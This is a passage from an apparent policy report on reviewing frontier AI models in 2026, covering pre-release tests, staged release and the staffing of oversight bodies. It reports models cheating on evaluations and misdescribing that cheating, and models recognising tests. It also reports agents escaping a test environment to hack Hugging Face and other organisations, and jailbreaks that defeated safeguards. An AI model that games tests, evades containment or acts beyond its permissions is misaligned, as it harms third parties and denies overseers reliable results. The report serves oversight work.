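A developer that wants to release a model to everyone would mainly claim that the release won't make serious cyberattacks much more likely. It might argue that the model isn't capable of such attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would be modest evidence for that. The Astra models succeeded, so their developer could hardly make the same argument and would have to show that safeguards prevent misuse. The Zero Energy results can't show this because the safeguards were off, so the developer would need separate tests in which skilled people try to get past them. AISI has published templates or examples for both kinds of argument.

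Writing out the argument makes this sort of gap easier to see. But the developer writes the safety case and wants to release the model, so it has little reason to look for a danger that nobody else has thought of. Reviewers need enough time and knowledge to attack the argument, not just check that every section is there.

Even a good test raises many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will catch 4 of the 5 dangerous models and wrongly flag 9 or 10 of the other 95. A flagged model then has about a 30% chance of being dangerous, and a cleared one still has about a 1% chance.

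A second test can reduce one kind of error but increases the other. The table is based on the assumption that the two tests are equally accurate and that their errors are independent.

| Rule (illustrative) | Models flagged | Dangerous models among them | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 13.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Flag only if both tests do | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Flag if either test does | 22.9 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

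One flag might justify another week of testing, but a long ban should need stronger evidence. It is also optimistic to assume that the tests are independent. If a model behaves well in one test because it recognises that it is being tested, it may recognise the second test too.

De Mooy would let a review end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to give written reasons for each. Belfield suggests that reviewers could also require stronger safeguards or further training. De Mooy wants release to be the default when time runs out. This protects developers from officials who put off a decision, but it also allows a model to be released before testing is finished. Her fixed delay would solve this if the reviewers realised early enough that they needed one.

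A review also goes out of date. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* followed on 17 November, and the newer Astra solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time the older one took. A review of the first model would have been a poor guide to the second. Reviewers also need to hear about problems that appear in use, but Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

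### Cheating, recognition and time

AISI defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model in its July 2026 analysis tried to cheat. The news site The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI thinks its monitoring may have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that how developers train a model matters more than its ability.

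Asking a model about cheating is not a reliable way to detect it. When AISI questioned the models, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has staff review transcripts before it publishes a capability result.

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the testers scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither is clearly right, because a model that cheated on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly. A law with a 40-hour threshold would cover the model under some of these scoring methods but not others.

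Models can also recognise tests. In an experiment that AISI reported in April, an open-source agent in a supposedly sealed test environment worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its operators. AISI considers recognition the main limitation of its September results on Astra. It could bias those results in either direction, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or may attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real.

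On 9 September, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. One reason is that a model that behaves well in *n* independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a hundred clean runs, for example, the model could still fail in about 3% of uses. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 clean runs that are similar to real use.

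Short reviews favour tests that already exist, and a new kind of danger is the least likely to have one. Reviewers can run many attempts on Zero Energy at once and finish within days, but AISI took five months to build it, and the American review lasts at most 30 days.

Ready-made tests also become less informative over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training. OpenAI then built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. So a company can sometimes make a new test quickly, at least for a familiar ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a harder test that uses real software and hardware. Most of the test's medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and Astra solved none at the top level.

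Outsiders may have to wait even longer for results. AISI tested Astra's behaviour before release but published its findings 25 days after the system card, and its report on Zero Energy came out two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have seen both sooner. AISI warns that faster release cycles could make it hard for outside testers to check their results properly.

### Harm before release

A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover what a company does in its own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal hacking test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This was the most striking of several such incidents that year. METR reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

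Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its own hacking tests. A configuration error had left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. AISI also cites a press report that one of Meta's models hacked another company during testing.

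AISI also had an incident, during an exercise that by its own account involved seven models and 122 runs. It had deliberately switched off the classifiers and allowed internet access, to match what a human attacker could do. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that researchers traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but less realistic.

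A model can also do harm before release if someone steals its weights, or if staff rely on it for important work before anyone has checked how it behaves. By the time the model is ready for sale, the developer has paid to build it and may have promised it to customers, so refusing a release is harder than stopping a project that has barely begun.

### Reviewing earlier

Belfield would start the review before training. Companies would first notify the government of any planned run above a computing threshold. Later they would have to submit a safety case covering the model's expected abilities, the security of its weights and the plans for testing it. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Companies that refused would not be allowed to build up large numbers of advanced chips.

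This would warn governments long before release and let them demand better security in time to prevent a theft. But the reviewers would have to judge a forecast, because there would be no model to test. They might approve nearly everything, or block runs based on a guess. In 2024, Belfield expected the burden to be small, since companies already assessed the risks and carried out such runs only once or twice a year. But Anthropic alone finished training three models between July and October 2026.

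Delay could also be expensive. If a company had 100,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour, leaving them idle for 30 days would waste $144 million, or $4.8 million a day. The company could usually find other work for the chips, which would reduce the loss, but its release would still be delayed.

Reviewing a model before internal deployment requires no forecast, because the model already exists. OpenAI says it has done something similar itself, using an alignment evaluation that could block GPT-6 Astra from internal use. But a company tries many versions of a model during development, and an outside review of each one would slow ordinary research, including safety research. Reviewers could instead step in when ability jumps, or when staff want to give a model access to the internet or the company's own code.

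That might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents escaped during a test, and nobody can measure a model's hacking ability without testing it. Rules on containing and monitoring models would have to apply from the first risky test. AISI suggests both containment and monitoring but warns that they could become less reliable as models get better at escaping. Such rules would also cover many harmless models, since nobody would yet know which ones were dangerous, but they would probably cost much less than delaying a training run.

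## What does releasing a model in stages achieve?

Before a model is deployed, reviewers have to predict what will happen once many people use it. Staged deployment relies less on that prediction. The developer releases the model to successively wider groups and decides after each step whether to continue. This can reveal problems while the model still has few users. It can also give network defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities.

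### The steps

No law fixes the stages, and developers combine or skip some of them. A full sequence might look like this:

| Step | What the developer should learn | What should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Whether the model keeps to its instructions, and what it can do with good tools | Unexplained rule-breaking, or weights that a thief could easily copy |
| Trusted partners | What skilled outsiders can do with the model, and how fast they can repair the flaws it finds | A large backlog of serious flaws, or a partner that lets others in |
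| Limited public version with safeguards | How often users get past the safeguards, and how often the safeguards block harmless work | A jailbreak that gives back the dangerous ability |
| Full access | How much serious misuse occurs | Misuse that the developer can stop only by closing accounts |
| Release of the weights | Little that it can still act on | There is no next step, and no way back |

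Without stopping conditions, a staged release only sets when each step happens. The conditions are useful because a developer can reverse any of the first four steps, as Anthropic did in June when it switched off two models in one evening. It can't reverse the last step, releasing the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, share copies and run the model where nobody can monitor it.

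OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had already trained and published their own copy. Each release put the model's weights on the internet, so OpenAI could delay the next version but could not withdraw the ones it had already published.

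### The releases of 2026

Developers of closed models now stage releases mostly by varying who may use a model and which safeguards apply. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners for Claude Mythos Preview, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted to test new safeguards on a weaker model, where a failure would do less damage, before any general release of models like Mythos Preview.

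Anthropic wrote in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release models in this class to the public. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Releasing a separate public version keeps the dangerous ability from the public only while the safeguards work, which is why the jailbreak mattered so much. Staging did help in one way, since the problem came to light while Anthropic could still switch the model off. But Anthropic had not said in May how strong the safeguards needed to be, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had met its own condition.

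OpenAI made a similar split. It already ran Daybreak, a programme that lets defenders use a specialised model called GPT-5.5-Cyber (The Hacker News, 2026). After the government limited the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, according to the company's launch announcement, and only a small group of testers gets the full hacking functions.

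Business Today reported that Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. A company may restrict a launch for reasons other than safety, such as a shortage of chips or a wish to get feedback from large customers first. If the company published its condition for widening access, it would be easier to tell whether the restriction was a safety measure.

Developers of open models can also release them in stages, but only before they publish the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold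 with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

### The adaptation buffer

Delaying a model's wide release is useful only if somebody prepares in the meantime. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She uses the term in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to a proposal to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

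Toner accepts that terrorists could misuse advanced AI but thinks permanent restriction would fail. The cost of training the very best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government can monitor a few giant data centres, but if the same ability will soon run on a gaming computer, the government would have to monitor almost everyone. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large plot of land a suspect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case for reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread.

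For hacking, Toner suggests training critical infrastructure operators, using the best models to build new defensive tools and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broader vaccines. A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks, but a new vaccine takes much longer, so the same buffer probably gives less protection against biological attacks.

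Open models limit how long a staged release can keep defenders ahead of attackers. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Suppose defenders get a closed model on day 0, and an open model with the same abilities appears on day 120. If the developer releases the closed model to everyone without safeguards on day 30, attackers can use it too, so the defenders' head start is only 30 days. If the developer waits until day 200, the head start is 120 days, because attackers can use the open model from then on. The head start is min(*r*, *L*), where *r* is the day of unrestricted release and *L* is the lag of open models in days.

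| Lag of open models | Head start if released on day 30 | Released on day 120 | Released on day 210 | Released on day 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (120 days) | 30 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 months (180 days) | 30 | 120 | 180 | 180 |
| 7 months (210 days) | 30 | 120 | 210 | 210 |

In July, AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and an almost seven-month-old one on simulated networks. A developer has to decide when to release its model before it knows which figure is right. Releasing on day 120 would take nothing from defenders' head start if the lag is four months, but would shorten it by 90 days if the lag is seven.

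The lag may not be stable either. AISI had measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025, so it seemed to be shrinking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking, based on GLM-5.3 and a different set of tests. AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

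A rival's closed model can end the head start sooner. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to developers on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. GPT-5.5 scored close to Mythos Preview on AISI's hacking tests. After that, keeping roughly that level of hacking ability away from criminals depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's restraint. Holding back a model therefore achieves much less if rivals don't do the same.

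Toner points out that defenders can also lengthen the buffer by starting earlier. If tests of weaker models had shown what was coming, and defenders had begun 60 days before day 0, they would have had 180 days instead of 120 without any company having to delay anything.

Repairs take up part of the head start. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Anthropic says that writing a patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average, about the length of Z.ai's hold. Writing and installing a patch would therefore take roughly 57 days. A 120-day head start would leave 63 days for finding and checking flaws. With a 30-day head start, a typical company would be exposed for 27 days even if its supplier had learned of the flaw on day 0.

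### What the partners did with the time

Glasswing's partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

By October the totals were much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that developers had released over 9,300 patches. That is about one patch for every fourteen flaws, though one patch can repair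 several. The same article says the figures came from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the survey missed most of what its partners found.

Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, went more slowly. By May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing them, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

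*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical. It reports that in November Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes, 15 of them from the previous two months. The ledger appears to cover Anthropic's open-source scans rather than partners' own code, so this doesn't contradict the 9,300 patches. The 217 is probably too low, since VulnCheck itself counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Even so, a few hundred fixes in seven months is a poor result for software that the rest of the industry depends on.

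VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of those 442 flaws, and suggests that the danger was exaggerated. That might be true, but an effective head start for defenders would also keep the number low, because they would fix the flaws before attackers could use them.

The quality of the reports depended on who checked them. Of 1,752 serious open-source findings that outside security firms or Anthropic's staff had examined by May, 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic later launched a scanner that sends its findings straight to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from it and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Skipping human review saves Anthropic time but leaves volunteers to check the findings.

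Anthropic's figures also suggest that access to the best model was not the main constraint on fixing flaws. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. They were faster largely because they were fixing their own code. If the main constraint is repair, paying maintainers could do more good than another month of restricted access. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced another $35 million in credits for open-source work, including patching. Credits can help automate repairs, but they don't pay volunteers for their time.

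For a single flaw, defenders' head start can be much shorter than the lag between models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, because other models increasingly find the same bugs and a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for months. A published fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox fixes into working exploits before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each.

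### Who gets the head start

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. It said that they built or maintained critical software but gave no other public criteria, so an unlisted company couldn't tell how to qualify. All eleven named partners were American. The partners were also bound at first by confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic relaxed in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

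It makes sense to start with large software companies. A small clinic in Portugal can't do much with Mythos, but it benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows. Such repairs don't fix the clinic's own booking system, though, or the software at a foreign bank that wrote most of its own code. Adding partners also adds risk, since each one is another place where an attacker might steal an account.

Anthropic has since widened access and made the criteria clearer. In June it added about 150 organisations, subject to security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it set up three levels of access. According to Punto Informatico, defensive work requires an identity check and a subscription, while simulated attacks require a verified organisation with stronger login security. Anthropic and the US government together vet applicants for the least restricted level, which covers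 systems such as power grids. The requirements for the lower levels address much of the complaint about secret criteria, but a French grid operator seeking the least restricted level would still depend on an American company and the American government.

Developers also gain commercially. Once the free credits run out, Glasswing partners pay $25 per million tokens they send to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produces. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, and VulnCheck wondered whether Glasswing was mainly marketing. The profit motive is a reason to let somebody else choose the partners, or at least hear appeals, though it doesn't make the restriction wrong, and Anthropic might have earned more by selling to everyone. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this work.

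Defenders outside these programmes can end up worse off than attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards on American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help investigating, so it used GLM-5.2. Supporters of open models cite this as a reason to publish weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the counterargument that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face's experience also supports giving verified defenders access before an emergency, which wouldn't require publishing weights.

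### Theft and internal use

If someone stole the weights, defenders would immediately lose their head start against the thief. If a spy agency copied the model on day 20, defenders would have had only 20 days' head start against it, whatever the developer did next. The agency might keep the copy to itself, and the restriction would then still protect against ordinary criminals. But defenders might not know about the theft and could go on planning as if they had 120 days. A developer with weak security for the weights should therefore not start a release, even to the first partner.

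Staging also doesn't prevent harm from internal use, such as July's break-in at Hugging Face. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves. Even for misuse, she doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, as they might under short timelines.

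## Do the reviewers have enough people, access and independence?

Somebody has to run the tests, judge the results and decide whether a staged release should continue. A body that does this needs institutional capacity: skilled staff, money, technical access to the models, legal power to insist on that access, security clearances, and enough independence to report bad news. A shortage of one can make the rest useless, since even highly skilled testers can't test a model if its developer won't give them access.

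### What the three main bodies have

The United States, Britain and the European Union each have a public body that examines frontier models. The American body, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

| Body | Resources | What it may demand | What it must ask for |
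|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026 | Nothing | Models, documents, help with testing |
| AISI (UK) | About $80 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Nothing | Models, documents, help with testing |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | Documents, access to models, safety measures, withdrawal from the EU market | Access to models not yet on sale in the EU |

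CAISI's budget is $10 million, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth that of AISI, its British counterpart. The think tank IFP also counts a government loan, which brings CAISI's total to about $15 million.

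Neither CAISI nor AISI can compel a developer to do anything. The export powers that the Commerce Department used in June belong to a different bureau, so the American government can shut down a model more easily than it can require testing.

The European Commission has much stronger powers, which it exercises through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't make developers wait for permission to release a model, so the office may start examining a model after the public has begun using it. Developers also have until August 2027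 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office's staff do many things besides testing models, such as supporting research and encouraging European companies to use AI. A panel of up to 60 independent scientists can warn the office about a dangerous model, but its members are part-time advisers who can't spend a month testing every release.

### How many people would the reviews take?

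If eight developers each submit six models a year and each review lasts 30 days, an average of about four reviews will be open at once (48 × 30 / 365). If each review needs ten specialists, the reviewing body needs about 40 people.

Ten people is a reasonable number for one review. The team would need experts in hacking, biology and chemistry; engineers who can get the model to perform at its best; and people to check the steps it took. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test can look successful if the tester checks only the final answer, even though the agent made a huge mistake on the way.

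Forty people would have no time for leave or building new tests, and couldn't cope with a busy month. The table adds these needs one at a time, using IFP's estimate that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year in total.

| Assumption added | People | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four reviews at a time, and no other work | 40 | $14 million |
| A fifth of working time goes to leave and training | 50 | $17.5 million |
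| A third of the remaining time goes to building tests | 75 | $26 million |
| Enough staff for seven reviews at a time | 131 | $46 million |

Even if developers submitted models at random times, more than four reviews would be open at once about 36% of the time, and more than seven about 5% of the time. Real submissions would probably bunch more, because companies launch in response to one another. For example, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later.

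At IFP's price, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 28 people, enough for fewer than three reviews at a time, with nothing left for computing. AISI has enough technical staff for the third row of the table but perhaps not the fourth, and it also does research. DSIT, the British ministry responsible for AISI, says AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, but in the example 48 arrive in one year. Jordamøn reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Some of these may have been much smaller than a full review.

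IFP thinks CAISI needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, a request it prepared before Mythos Preview appeared. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, told a House hearing that the need was closer to $100 million. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That comparison isn't very informative, since the number of models to test doesn't grow with the size of the government.

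CAISI may find it easier to get money than staff. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the same hearing that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty". Short stints would bring in people who know the latest methods, but many would expect their next job to be at a company they were reviewing.

Computing is another cost. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". But the expense varies widely. At the median price, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, far less than the salaries of the people who built the range.

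### Access that a developer can withdraw

DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 says AISI had secured access agreements with the major developers. In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, and that similar American organisations got access.

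Anthropic has not explained why it withheld the model. Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked it to, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, but nobody has confirmed this. Anthropic had reason to be careful even without such a request, because the June letter had barred every foreigner from an earlier Mythos model. The company said it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad.

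AISI had also recently published an account of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during its tests. There is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic. But a reviewer that depends on a developer's goodwill has to consider that it could lose access to the next model if it publishes an embarrassing report.

On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test either company's new models. AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so OpenAI seems not to have cut off its access for long, if at all.

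According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, a committee of the British Parliament wants to establish AISI in statute, and OpenAI has suggested giving the institute a central role in any new British regime. A statute could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would not necessarily have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which at first went only to vetted American organisations. The EU's powers have the same limit. A model that nobody sells in Britain or the EU could still put them at risk, because an attacker who steals it or misuses it in America can reach their hospitals and banks.

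Access can be a problem within one government too. IFP reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still couldn't use Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic announced it.

### Secrecy and political control

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he supported using the NSA's expertise but asked the officials to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He pointed out that CAISI had used its public reports to warn businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

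CAISI may not have stopped publishing entirely. Its parent institute, NIST, lists on its website an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's report. But in November the Associated Press still said CAISI had stopped publishing its research. If CAISI publishes results only for Chinese models, American customers will learn less about the models they are most likely to use.

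CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. A White House official said the move was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics feared that political staff might alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry. Both could happen, because the officials who can increase CAISI's budget can also tell it which results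 they don't want.

The NSA has the clearances and hacking expertise that most outside reviewers lack, but it has a different problem with independence. Under the June order, its director helps set the classified threshold and also decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already handle secret work, and their contracts restrict outside business, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Adding an assessor would take time from a review that lasts only 30 days, but its staff wouldn't have to wait months for clearances.

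Public reviewers also rely on people and tests from the industry. According to AISI, its technology chief, Jade Leung, used to lead a team at OpenAI and now also advises the prime minister, and its chief scientist has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI could hardly do its work without such people. CAISI has turned to the data company Scale AI for a test of dangerous chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions that Scale kept private so that models couldn't learn them in advance. Meta, one of the developers being tested, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. That doesn't make the questions bad, but CAISI needs enough chemists of its own to check them.

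### An agency, an industry body or private verifiers

Dario Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency could demand access without relying on developers' goodwill. But only Congress can create it, it would have to recruit at government salaries, and a president could pressure its director, as CAISI's recent history suggests. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, said "there will not be an FDA for AI".

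Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different design in July 2026. According to the South African news site TechCentral, he wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, and independent technical experts would hold most seats on its board. At first, developers would submit their models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea.

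Such a body could start sooner than an agency and pay salaries closer to the industry's. Hassabis hoped to have it running by the end of the year. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that international standards bodies in finance worked because countries that ignored them suffered penalties. He thinks with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". The proposal also includes no way to get Chinese developers to submit their models to an American body, and the Commerce Department could still send another letter like the one in June.

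Finra is also a doubtful model because it oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk angering any one of them. A frontier AI body would have perhaps eight large payers, and losing one could mean losing an eighth of its budget. A compulsory fee, like the one drug companies pay the FDA, would largely solve this, because developers would owe it regardless of what the reviewers found. Split eight ways, IFP's $84 million comes to $10.5 million each, a small expense for the largest developers.

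A third proposal relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government accredits to check developers' safety practices. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve these bodies and given the developers they certified some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. Several verifiers could try different methods, and the state wouldn't need to employ the specialists. But if developers choose and pay their verifier, each verifier has a reason to be slightly more lenient than its rivals. Legal protection makes this worse, because injured people could find it harder to sue even though nobody yet knew whether certification was a reliable sign of safety.

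Private verification reduces the number of specialists the government needs, but it would still need some to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

### What happened with the 737 MAX

The FAA relies heavily on the companies it regulates, which complicates Amodei's comparison with aviation. It authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check parts of a design on its behalf. This makes sense, since they know the aircraft best and the FAA could never hire enough engineers to replace them.

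Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had made this software more powerful during development, and the FAA's experts did not fully understand the change when they certified the plane. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. The FAA had delegated some certification work to Boeing employees, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure.

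An international review in 2019 found that the FAA office supervising Boeing's delegated programme had about 45 people, while the programme had about 1,500. Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had a competing plane, but the FAA still had five years for its review, from Boeing's application in 2012 to certification in 2017. The time didn't help much because the reviewers lacked the information and staff to see what had changed.

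Delegation has a good record as well. From early 2009 until the first MAX crash, only one passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline, and the FAA delegated extensively throughout. After the MAX crashes, Congress kept delegation but tightened it. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and gave them more protection from interference.

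AI reviewers would probably have to rely on developers even more than the FAA relies on aircraft makers. Engineers have had decades to work out what evidence shows that a wing is strong enough, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model will follow its instructions. Reviewers would also have trouble noticing late changes, as the FAA did, because a developer can alter a model's abilities with brief further training. Delegating routine checks to AI companies could still work if the government approved the employees involved, saw the raw results and repeated a sample of the tests itself. Repeating tests takes staff and access, so the government would still need enough of both.

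### Hiring auditors by 31 December

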